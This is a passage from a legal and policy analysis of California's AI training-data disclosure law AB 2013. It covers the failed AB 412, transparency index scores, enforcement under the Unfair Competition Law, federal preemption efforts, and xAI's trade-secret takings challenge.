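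The sponsors' technical witness was Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who builds tools that protect artists' work from AI. He replied that the technology for finding identical or very similar files is well known. He said the first algorithm dates from 1993 and that large storage companies sell products that do it. Bauer-Kahan added that a nonprofit had shown legislators a live search of public training datasets, using their own pictures, and that it returned results instantly.

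Duplicate files on a company's disks are easier to find than a cropped drawing, but the live search comes close to what AB 412 required. The bill also called for a good-faith search reasonably calculated to be accurate and complete, which allows some errors. For images, at least, the sponsors seem to have the stronger argument.

An industry coalition objected that developers clean and divide their data before training, so a matching file may never have been used in training. The coalition is right, so a match proves only that the company has a copy. Knowing that can still be useful, because in the lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but downloading pirated copies was not. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff reported that each author in the settlement could expect about $3,000.

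Removing the documentation duty also created a gap that neither side seems to have discussed at the hearing. The bill required a developer to search the datasets and records it "maintained" and to keep the requests it received, but not to keep the datasets themselves. A developer that had deleted its images after training could search what remained in good faith and find nothing.

More broadly, EFF argued that AB 412 would burden independent developers and nonprofits, and that federal copyright law leaves no room for a state law of this kind. The June 30 text partly addresses the first complaint by covering only models that have a commercial use or a reasonably foreseeable one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff doubted the second because the bill didn't forbid training or charge for it. They were less sure whether a court might find that it obstructed the purposes of federal law, since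 the Ninth Circuit has no clear test.

### How AB 412 failed

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 on May 12, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*, 2026). That July it became a two-year bill, so it could not advance until 2026 (Mullin, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, EFF, 2025). The Senate privacy committee then approved it 6–2 and the Judiciary Committee 12–0.

On August 3 the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on the suspense file, a list of bills that the committee sets aside and decides on together. Ten days later the committee held it there. *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the outcome as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The session ended on August 31, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

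### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose in general. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data, including its five largest sources of licensed material. Five concern the data's properties: its size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could reproduce it.

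| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

These scores are from before AB 2013 took effect, so they reflect what companies chose to reveal without it. The California summaries would probably not raise them much, because the index scores companies on whether they name the largest sources in each category, and the three big laboratories' summaries don't name any.

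IBM's perfect scores show that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, but disclosure might cost OpenAI more, since IBM sells to businesses, which may care more about where the data came from. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies focused on business customers earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing data, computing and other inputs. The hospital may therefore get more from its choice of supplier, or from its contract, than from a public summary. It would still not learn about the exam questions, because none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

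The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the index's indicators and made others stricter. Those changes do not as easily explain the drop in cooperation. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. This drop strengthens the case for a legal duty to disclose, since companies can decline a researcher's request.

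### Do broad summaries inform anybody?

The index counts disclosures but does not measure whether anyone benefits from them. According to Whitmer and Rashkovich, xAI told the district court that consumers do not care about training data. A sceptic could accept that people do care and still argue that the summaries are too general to help, since most of the statements in them would be true of any large model. Swapping the company names in OpenAI's and xAI's summaries would leave little to correct apart from the dates and model names.

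Whitmer and Rashkovich compare AB 2013 to a rule requiring an ingredient label, and point out that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. The comparison fits the law's purpose but makes the summaries sound more informative than they are. A person with a nut allergy can use a food label because it names each ingredient, and a label that said "food from various suppliers" would not help. The summaries' vagueness is a reason to demand better answers, though, and the law's twelve items leave room for them.

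A summary can be useful even if few customers read it, because journalists, researchers and competitors can check it and tell others what they find. Johnston, for example, could question Anthropic's "billions of tokens" only because the company had published that figure.

Writing a summary might also lead a company to review its own records, which would be valuable because, by some accounts, many AI firms avoid documenting the data they have. There is little evidence so far that the summaries have had this effect. If Johnston is right that a model wrote most of Anthropic's summary, a company can produce one without reviewing its records closely.

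## How the law can be enforced, and federal efforts to override state AI laws

AB 2013 sets no fine, names no agency to enforce it and gives nobody an express right to sue. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged this gap in their April 2024 analysis of the bill and wrote that enforcement would "likely occur" through the Unfair Competition Law. That much older California statute lets the state and some private parties sue over almost any unlawful business practice.

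### From a missing summary to a lawsuit

The Unfair Competition Law begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. California courts describe the first of these words as "borrowing" from other laws. A business practice that breaks another statute is unlawful, so it also violates the Unfair Competition Law, which supplies the remedies the other statute lacks. A claim over training data would have four steps:

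1. AB 2013 required the defendant to post a summary by a certain date.
2. The defendant posted nothing, or left out something the law requires.
3. This was a business practice.
4. The plaintiff is someone whom section 17204 of the same code allows to sue.

The borrowed statute doesn't have to allow private suits itself. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a claim on a federal bank disclosure law, although Congress had repealed its provision for private suits. A legislature can explicitly bar such claims. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, states that it cannot serve as the basis for a private suit under any other law.

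AB 2013 does not expressly rule out private lawsuits. The industry coalition asked for a provision that would do so in 2024, and the committee's staff replied that bills do not usually list the actions they are not meant to allow. That reply is reasonable for suits brought directly under AB 2013, but not for claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which remain available unless the legislature rules them out.

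The third step excludes some developers. California appeals courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" who can be sued under the Unfair Competition Law, so that law can't be used to enforce a city's duty to disclose the training data for a chatbot it builds. A student who gives away an image generator could argue that doing so isn't a business practice.

A plaintiff could also challenge a false or misleading summary without first proving that it violated AB 2013, because the word "fraudulent" covers practices likely to deceive the public.

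### Who can sue

The attorney general can enforce AB 2013, and so can the district attorneys of California's 58 counties and the lawyers of some large cities and counties. Jones Walker describes enforcement as being at the attorney general's discretion, which is too narrow. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the state's Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek penalties for violations outside his own county. A local prosecutor could therefore bring a statewide case even if the attorney general preferred to wait. An injunction for xAI against Attorney General Rob Bonta might not bind that prosecutor, and it would not bind a private plaintiff.

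Private plaintiffs face stricter requirements. Until 2004 anyone could sue on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the unlawful practice.

The most helpful precedent for a customer is *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." The California Supreme Court held that buyers had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label. A subscriber to an AI service could argue that she would not have paid for it if she had known about its training data. But unlike the lock buyers, who had read a label, she had nothing to read because the developer posted no summary. She would have to show that she would have looked for one,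 and that a summary only as general as the law requires would have changed her mind.

Someone who uses a chatbot for free has probably lost no money. An illustrator may have lost a licensing fee, but the copying caused that loss, not the missing training data summary. A competitor might have a stronger claim if it could trace lost sales to the missing summary.

A private plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles can obtain an injunction and restitution (the return of money the defendant took from her), but not damages. Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties. Private suits over AB 2013 are therefore possible but not very attractive, except perhaps as class actions on behalf of many paying subscribers.

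### What posting nothing could cost

In a public case, the obvious remedy is an injunction ordering the developer to post a summary. The court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and prosecutors have four years to sue. The statute doesn't define a single violation, so judges choose a unit that suits the case:

- **People.** In a 1973 case against the Jayhill Corporation, whose salesmen sold encyclopedias door to door, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per victim. It was interpreting the parallel penalty for false advertising.
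- **Days.** In 2017 an appeals court upheld about $6.8 million in penalties against Overstock.com for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had counted by the day.
- **Communications.** In 2022 an appeals court approved about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted misleading communications, such as brochures, at $1,250 each.

In another example involving Saltbox, the invented maker of a cooking assistant, the company released the assistant on March 1, 2026, fine-tuned it substantially in August, and had still posted no training data disclosure by the end of November. It has 40,000 paying customers in California.

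| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each release or modification without a summary | 2 | $5,000 |
| Each of the twelve items, for each release or modification | 24 | $60,000 |
| Each day from March 1 to November 30 | 275 | $687,500 |
| Each paying customer in California | 40,000 | $100,000,000 |

The broadest way of counting violations gives a maximum penalty 20,000 times as large as the narrowest. Saltbox would argue for the count in the first row, because the duty in section 3111 applies to each release. It could add that the legislature expressly provided for counting violations by day in another part of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers defendants who disobey an injunction, but did not do so here. The state would reply that every customer used the product without information the law entitled them to.

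Counting violations by day seems the most natural method for an omission that continues until somebody fixes it. Courts have counted by person or communication mostly in cases about statements a company made to customers, and Saltbox made no such statements.

These figures are also maximums. The judge considers circumstances such as how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty. At $50 per customer, the penalty in the last row would be $2 million. If Saltbox then intentionally ignored an injunction for 30 days, it could owe another $180,000, at the maximum of $6,000 a day.

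A large laboratory could easily pay the daily total. It would care more about an injunction specifying what its summary must contain, because every other developer would read the order too.

### The budget and the record so far

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, asked for money for this work. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025) lists one position and $340,000 for AB 2013 in the 2025–26 fiscal year, and $329,000 a year after that. The legislature had classified the bill as having no fiscal effect. Its budget analysts noticed the mismatch, accepted the department's explanation that it was a matter of timing, and raised no concerns. The committee's staff recommended holding the request open.

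The money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties from earlier cases and pays for new consumer protection work. The committee expected the fund to end the year with $361.8 million. The governor's proposed budget for the department (State of California, *Department of Justice*) includes $51.3 million in spending from the fund that year, and AB 2013 would account for about two-thirds of one percent of that spending. One employee can search websites for missing summaries and write letters, but a contested case against a company like OpenAI would need lawyers from elsewhere in the department.

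No enforcement action, investigation or private suit under AB 2013 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026 that the attorney general had not begun any enforcement, and on November 30 Popular AI still described an enforcement action as something a developer "could face". State investigations often begin confidentially, though, so the state may already have looked at some developers' summaries.

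Other cases against the same companies are not enforcement of AB 2013, though they are easily mistaken for it. Bonta's office has investigated xAI over nonconsensual sexually explicit images. On October 14, eight states' attorneys general sued OpenAI under their own laws on unfair and deceptive practices. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the core allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Those suits show that state attorneys general are willing to use general consumer law against AI developers, and AB 2013 relies on the same kind of law.

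If California brings a case, the easiest first target would be a developer that has posted no summary. To sue over a vague summary, the state would have to persuade a court of what "high-level" requires, while xAI's constitutional challenge is still undecided.

### The executive order of December 2025

The federal government could override AB 2013. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and targets state laws in several ways. None of them cancels AB 2013 directly. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution, but a president's instructions to his own agencies are not that kind of law. ZwillGen therefore told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

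The order's most direct means of challenging state AI laws is an AI Litigation Task Force in the federal Justice Department. The department created it in a January 9, 2026 memo, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The Institute for Law & AI says the task force is to sue over state laws that the U.S. attorney general considers unlawful. The order lists two possible grounds for these suits and allows the department to use any others it finds.

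A challenge to AB 2013 under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, looks weak. The law treats a developer in Texas exactly like one in San Francisco. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork, even though most of the farmers who bore the cost were in other states. AB 2013 is also easier to comply with than the pork rules, since developers have to write a web page, while farmers had to rebuild barns.

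The second ground is that existing federal rules override the state law. No federal statute clearly regulates what developers must disclose about training data, so it is hard to see what AB 2013 would conflict with. The task force's best arguments may be the constitutional ones xAI is already making.

The Justice Department can also help a company without suing anyone, by filing a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view but does not bind the judge. In August 2026 it filed one supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

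The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. One criterion, quoted by Morrison Foerster (2025), covers laws that make companies report information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". AB 2013 could meet that criterion if xAI's argument is correct. Baker Botts included AB 2013 among the laws that the list might cover, but noted that the order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

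Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24, six weeks after the deadline, that the department had not completed or announced the list, so AB 2013 was not on any official list. In July, a new federal proposal again singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The proposal's objection is to laws that might change what a model says, and AB 2013 does not regulate outputs.

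Listing a state's law would not invalidate it, but the state could lose federal funding. The order directs the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states with listed laws. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) adds that other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state not enforcing such laws while it receives the money. California could challenge these conditions in court, because an agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose them.

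If California accepted the federal money and promised not to enforce AB 2013, the duty to publish would remain in the Civil Code. A subscriber who had lost money could still sue under the Unfair Competition Law, because she doesn't need the state to bring her claim.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override AB 2013 with a statute that says so, which lawyers call express preemption. It has tried several times to restrain state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill, and Goodwin warned that it would override California's AI laws if enacted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and Bonta and 35 other attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. The final bill did not include it.

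On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a narrower proposal. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

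AB 2013 probably fits that phrase, since it requires developers to describe the data they used in development. California could answer that the law regulates what a company tells the public when it releases a product, not how the company develops the model. If the phrase did cover AB 2013, the state could not enforce the law during those three years, but the law would still exist, and the state could presumably enforce it again afterwards.

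A safety group also criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that by September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that only a measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance before the November elections.

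| Federal action | What it can do to AB 2013 | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Task force lawsuit | Block or invalidate the law, if a court agrees | Task force set up in January 2026 |
| Commerce Department list | Nothing directly; marks laws for lawsuits and funding limits | Unpublished as of April 24, 2026 |
| Funding conditions | Press California not to enforce it | Ordered in December 2025, linked partly to the list |
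| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Probably suspend enforcement for three years, if enacted | Draft released in June 2026 |

At the end of November 2026, the duty to publish was still in force.

### One national rule or many state ones

The main argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with 50 different ones. Developers offer the same model in every state, so if each state adopted its own list of items and definition of a data point, a small company could spend more on summaries than on assembling its data. Trump also argues that differing state rules are too risky while the United States competes with China, in an industry that is spending trillions of dollars. And because people in any state can read a developer's website, California in effect decides what developers tell people in Ohio, who don't elect California's legislators.

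AB 2013 is a fairly weak example of the burden, though. OpenAI met the duty, or tried to, with about 260 words, and one page can serve readers in every state. The better complaint is that a company cannot easily predict whether a poor disclosure would cost it $5,000 or $100 million. A federal rule could fix that, but California could also fix it by amending the law to define a violation.

Supporters of state laws argue that waiting for Congress would leave people unprotected. In the November 2025 letter, the attorneys general wrote that states must be free to use existing laws and devise new ones, especially to protect children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Critics in both parties also told Fortune (2026) they feared Trump's order would benefit AI giants that already face little oversight.

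People can support both state and federal AI laws. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to create a comprehensive AI framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Congress could set a national minimum and let states require more, as it has in other areas of consumer protection.

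The case for a single federal rule is strongest when Congress has a rule to replace the state ones. The 2025 moratorium included no rule on training data. The Obernolte–Trahan draft has one for catastrophic risks, but as Law360 describes it, that rule would not give an illustrator or a hospital any information about where a model's data came from.

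## The trade-secret objection

AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, so a developer must post all twelve answers, even any it considers confidential. xAI argues that California is taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. To win on this claim, xAI has to show that the summary would reveal a real secret and that the Constitution treats the loss as a taking.

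### Why a list of websites can be a secret

California and federal law define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must have economic value because other people don't know it, and the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Information other than inventions can qualify, including customer lists and records of failed experiments.

Even a choice among public websites may be a trade secret. In its January 2026 motion, xAI gives the example of choosing data for a legal model. Many developers would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal database, or of collecting lawyers' briefs on common questions. Justia is public, but a rival may not know that its data is worth collecting, and the developer may have needed weeks of computing to find that out. xAI cites a 2006 federal decision that a novel combination of public information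 can be a trade secret.

xAI claims secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. It also values the mixture, meaning the balance of public and private data and of text, images and audio. Cleaning methods are revealing because a company that keeps one kind of page and discards another has shown what it thinks helps the model.

xAI also points out that judges have protected training data in copyright suits against AI developers, including OpenAI. Those suits concerned far more than a summary of a few hundred words, so they show that training data can be secret without showing that a general description of it is.

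xAI can more easily meet the second half of the definition. It uses confidentiality agreements, limits access, and runs exercises that simulate break-ins.

A trade secret can last forever, but it ends when the owner publishes it. Trade-secret law punishes people who steal a secret or break a promise to keep it, and a rival that reads xAI's website does neither. If xAI posted a detailed list of sources and won its case a year later, it could delete the page, but its competitors would still know what was on it. That is a good reason for xAI to ask for an injunction before trial.

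### What a rival could learn from a summary

Four of the twelve items seem most likely to expose something valuable. The table uses Saltbox, the invented maker of a cooking assistant.

| Item | From a broad answer, a rival learns | From a detailed answer, a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | That Saltbox used old cookbooks | Which 400 cookbooks to scan and which picture agency to call |
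| 2. How the data serves the purpose | That generated answers help the model explain substitutions | Which dataset improved which skill, and by how much |
| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | That Saltbox removed duplicates and names | How its software tells a good recipe page from a bad one |
| 11. Dates of first use | When Saltbox began training | Which dataset it added just before the assistant improved |

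AB 2013 does not seem to require most of the information in the right-hand column. Items 1 and 11 are less certain, because a strict official could want a name for each source and a date for each dataset.

A broad answer can still harm a developer, especially when it names a source that competitors had not thought of and can easily get. If no other company had thought of using cookbooks from the 1920s, the words "old cookbooks" would reveal most of the idea, and a rival could find and scan such books cheaply. But learning that Saltbox used conversations with its own testers, or that xAI used data from its users, would not give a rival that data.

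Dates would help a rival mainly when combined with other clues. Saltbox first used its testers' conversations, the survey and the generated answers in November 2025. If a tester told a rival that the assistant got much better at substitutions that December, the rival would look first at those three datasets. xAI does not list dates among its secrets, and its own summary includes several.

The mixture is easier to keep secret, because Saltbox's summary names six sources but not their proportions. Record counts don't reveal the proportions either, since developers often train a model on a small, good dataset several times. A rival that obtained the same six datasets and tried every mixture in steps of 10 percentage points, with at least 10% from each, would have 126 mixtures to test. In steps of 5 points, with at least 5% from each, it would have 11,628. Trials on small models, which take little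 compute, could eliminate many of these, but the rival would have to do that work itself.

xAI's own papers suggest that many possible answers would reveal no secret. PPC Land reports that the complaint gives "state and federal court websites" as an example of the detail California might demand, but the motion calls court websites an obvious source. For copyright and personal information, the motion claims secrets only if the law requires more than a yes or no. Its claim about size must also concern something more exact than the ranges it has already published.

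### Oregon's exemption for trade secrets

Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018 treats trade secrets differently. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Andrew R. Stolfi* (*Stolfi*, 2025), a manufacturer must report to a state agency if a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its price rose by 10% or more over the previous calendar year. The report covers costs, revenue, profit and the reasons for the increase. The agency then posts the information on its website.

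However, a manufacturer can mark information as a trade secret. If the information qualifies, the agency must withhold it unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports. The drug industry says the total had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023. As of the court's decision in August 2025, the agency had not published any of this information.

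Some of those claims were probably excessive. Courthouse News reported that Oregon's lawyer told the appeals court that one manufacturer's supposed secrets were all available in places such as press releases and financial filings. If AB 2013 had a similar exemption, developers might mark their data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods as secret and publish little.

An exemption would also need a different design in California, because developers post their summaries themselves and no agency sees them first. One model is California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a "safety valve". AB 2013 could allow similar redactions and require developers to state which item they redacted and why. Readers would at least know what was missing, though they would have to trust the company's reasons.

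xAI sees the law's three existing exemptions, for security, aircraft and national defense systems, as an admission that dataset information is valuable. That inference is weak. The exemptions depend on what a system is for, and a developer of an exempt system can keep even worthless information to itself.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". The Fourteenth Amendment extends the rule to the states. Courts recognize two main kinds of taking.

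A per se taking is one that requires compensation without any weighing of interests. The usual example is the government seizing or physically occupying property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms, because it took away the owners' right to keep people out. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that leaves land with no economic value is also a per se taking.

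A regulatory taking occurs when the government leaves the property with its owner but restricts it so severely that fairness requires payment. Courts use three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978):

- how far the rule upsets reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what an owner could sensibly have counted on when it put money into the property;
- how much value the owner loses;
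- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical invasion or an ordinary program that spreads burdens for the common good.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied these ideas to trade secrets. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them, which required submitting confidential data on health, safety and the environment. It sued over the government's use and disclosure of that data.

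The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property. It then found one *Penn Central* factor strong enough to decide the case. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data.

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No |
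| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | Confidentiality for data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | Disclosure of health, safety and environmental data, secret or not | No |

In the middle period, the government had promised confidentiality, so Monsanto could rely on it. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could either accept them or sell its pesticides only abroad. The first row is less intuitive, because no law had warned Monsanto that the government might disclose its data. The Court reasoned that a company in an industry of long-standing public concern should have expected the government might someday want the data published.

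Under *Monsanto*, a company with a good takings claim may also fail to get an injunction. The Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterward. xAI argues that California offers no way to pay for lost secrets, so a court should stop the disclosure. The state could answer that California's own courts hear compensation claims, though it is uncertain whether they would award anything for a trade secret that its owner had to post on a website.

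### xAI's two theories

xAI first argues that AB 2013 causes a per se taking. A landowner who must admit strangers still has the land, but a trade secret consists of little except the power to keep others out. Once xAI publishes it, the property is gone. The motion compares this to a 1960 case in which the Supreme Court required compensation because government action had destroyed suppliers' liens. The company clearly prefers this theory, since it avoids the *Penn Central* factors, and it reserves the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*.

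Its second theory is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking under all three factors. On the expectations factor, the company cites investments it made before the bill existed, when both state and federal law protected trade secrets. This argument is reasonable but may not be enough. For the years before 1972, Monsanto had also relied on a general federal trade-secret statute, and the Supreme Court held that the statute did not guarantee confidentiality. Laws that punish a rival for stealing a secret do not obviously guarantee that the state will never require disclosure.

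xAI argues that its trade secrets would lose value because rivals could copy its models once they knew its data. This seems exaggerated, since the law requires only a summary. A competitor would still need the data, the computing power and the engineers, and it would have to work out how much of each kind of data to use. But the law could harm xAI without letting rivals build an identical Grok, for example by saving a competitor three months of experiments.

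On the character of the law, xAI argues that the main beneficiaries are its competitors, because ordinary consumers cannot judge a model by the sources or sizes of its datasets. It relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report their cigarettes' ingredients to the state and allowed officials to publish them if that could reduce health risks. The First Circuit found that this was a taking and, in a passage xAI quotes, called for "more than a possible beneficial effect" before a state could destroy valuable secrets.

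The comparison with cigarettes is useful but imperfect. A full list of a brand's ingredients could bring a competitor close to the recipe, whereas AB 2013 requires a high-level summary. The public benefit was also easier to explain in Massachusetts, since some ingredients might make people ill. xAI would say that California has even less to justify its law, but that argument covers only consumers and leaves out artists and other people whose data a company used.

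### What Judge Bernal found missing

California replied that xAI had identified no specific secret that the law would expose. This is fairly easy to argue because the most concrete example in xAI's motion, the legal data, is about what "some" developers may do, and xAI never states that it did this itself.

xAI answers that rivals benefit even from partial disclosure. According to National Law Review, the complaint alleges that AB 2013 takes xAI's secrets or significantly reduces their value. xAI adds in its motion that a competitor who learned how much data xAI had could estimate what its own training lacked. This is plausible, but xAI must still identify a secret. Almost any fact about a company helps a competitor a little, and the Constitution doesn't require payment for every such fact.

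Judge Bernal's order of March 2026 sided with the state on this claim. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the main passages. The judge accepted that datasets matter a great deal in AI and that, "hypothetically", datasets and details about them could be trade secrets. But he found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented a ruling in its favor at that stage, and that the takings claim was unlikely to succeed "as pled", or as presented in the company's complaint. Law360's summary was that xAI had failed to show that the law would affect any trade secrets.

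The words "as pled" leave xAI a way forward. It could amend its complaint and give the details to the judge under seal, which keeps them out of the public record. A better claim would probably have to establish four facts:

1. xAI used a particular dataset, source or method.
2. Competitors do not know this and would gain from learning it.
3. AB 2013 requires xAI to reveal it, even in a high-level summary.
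4. xAI invested in it while it could reasonably expect to keep it secret.

For example, xAI might show that in June 2023 it bought an archive of engineering manuals from a small publisher that no rival had approached. If California read item 1 to require the publisher's name, the first three facts would be fairly clear. If it accepted "technical manuals from a commercial publisher", the third would be much harder to prove, because a rival would still have to find the publisher.

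The third fact is likely to be the hardest because xAI has already posted a summary that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. If California accepts that summary, AB 2013 has taken nothing from xAI. The company's property and vagueness claims therefore both depend on how much detail the state can demand. The attorney general could weaken both claims by announcing that broad answers are enough, but he would also give up the power to demand more detail.

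OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries create a similar difficulty. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general treats them as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show that complying would make it lose secrets in a way that the other two companies did not. He also thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen xAI's claim. Both points seem right, but the first matters more for now, because a company's expectations become relevant only if it has lost a secret.

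### How the Ninth Circuit treated drug makers' secrets

*Stolfi* is the most important recent precedent because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, which is deciding xAI's appeal. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), a trade association, sued over Oregon's drug-price law in 2019. It argued that publishing a manufacturer's trade secrets in the public interest would always be a taking. A district judge agreed in 2024. On August 26, 2025, the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling and a separate ruling on free speech.

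The panel accepted that the secrets were property but would not treat their disclosure as a per se taking. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*, that the *Lucas* rule might apply only to land, and that disclosure would not necessarily destroy all of a secret's value.

It then found that none of the three factors supported PhRMA:

- **Expectations.** The government has regulated drugs for more than a century, and states increasingly require openness about prices. Oregon's trade-secret law had also allowed disclosure in the public interest since 1987. The court compared the manufacturers to Monsanto after 1978, because they knew the terms and could stop selling in Oregon.
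- **Lost value.** Some secrets are combinations of facts. If the state published only part of a combination, the rest might keep much or all of its value.
- **Character.** Oregon was running a public program, not physically invading anyone's property, and its agency had to find a public interest before it published a secret.

PhRMA made its case harder by bringing a facial challenge, which required it to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking, including disclosures the agency had never made. The judges acknowledged that publishing a secret consisting of a single fact might destroy its value. They left open the possibility that a manufacturer could win a challenge to a particular disclosure.

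Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed. He reasoned more narrowly that Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy.

### Do AI companies resemble drug makers?

Parts of *Stolfi* clearly help California. Its discussion of combinations fits training data well, since a summary that names broad sources but not their proportions leaves much of the combination secret. The decision is also a serious obstacle to xAI's per se theory.

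*Stolfi* may not completely bar xAI's claim, though. PhRMA relied on *Lucas* and the total loss of value, while xAI relies mainly on *Cedar Point* and the right to keep others out. The Supreme Court decided *Cedar Point* 37 years after *Monsanto*, so xAI can argue that the law has changed since. But the Ninth Circuit discussed *Cedar Point* in *Stolfi* and still applied *Penn Central*. It also quoted its own earlier statement that "no one conceives of" disclosure requirements as physical takings.

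AI companies differ most from drug makers on the first *Penn Central* factor. Drug makers had a century of regulation behind them, but in early 2023 xAI faced no comparable body of law that would have led it to expect public questions about its datasets. The public was already concerned about AI, but *Monsanto* referred to long-standing concern together with significant regulation. California would also need something in its own law like the Oregon exception that persuaded Judge Bea.

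The state's best argument on expectations may be that xAI, like Monsanto after 1978, could choose between keeping its secrets and keeping its Californian customers. It had from the signing of AB 2013 until the first deadline to decide. For a model released after the signing, the situation is close to the one in *Monsanto*. Grok-1 came out earlier, so xAI had that choice only if withdrawing the model would have ended the duty to disclose.

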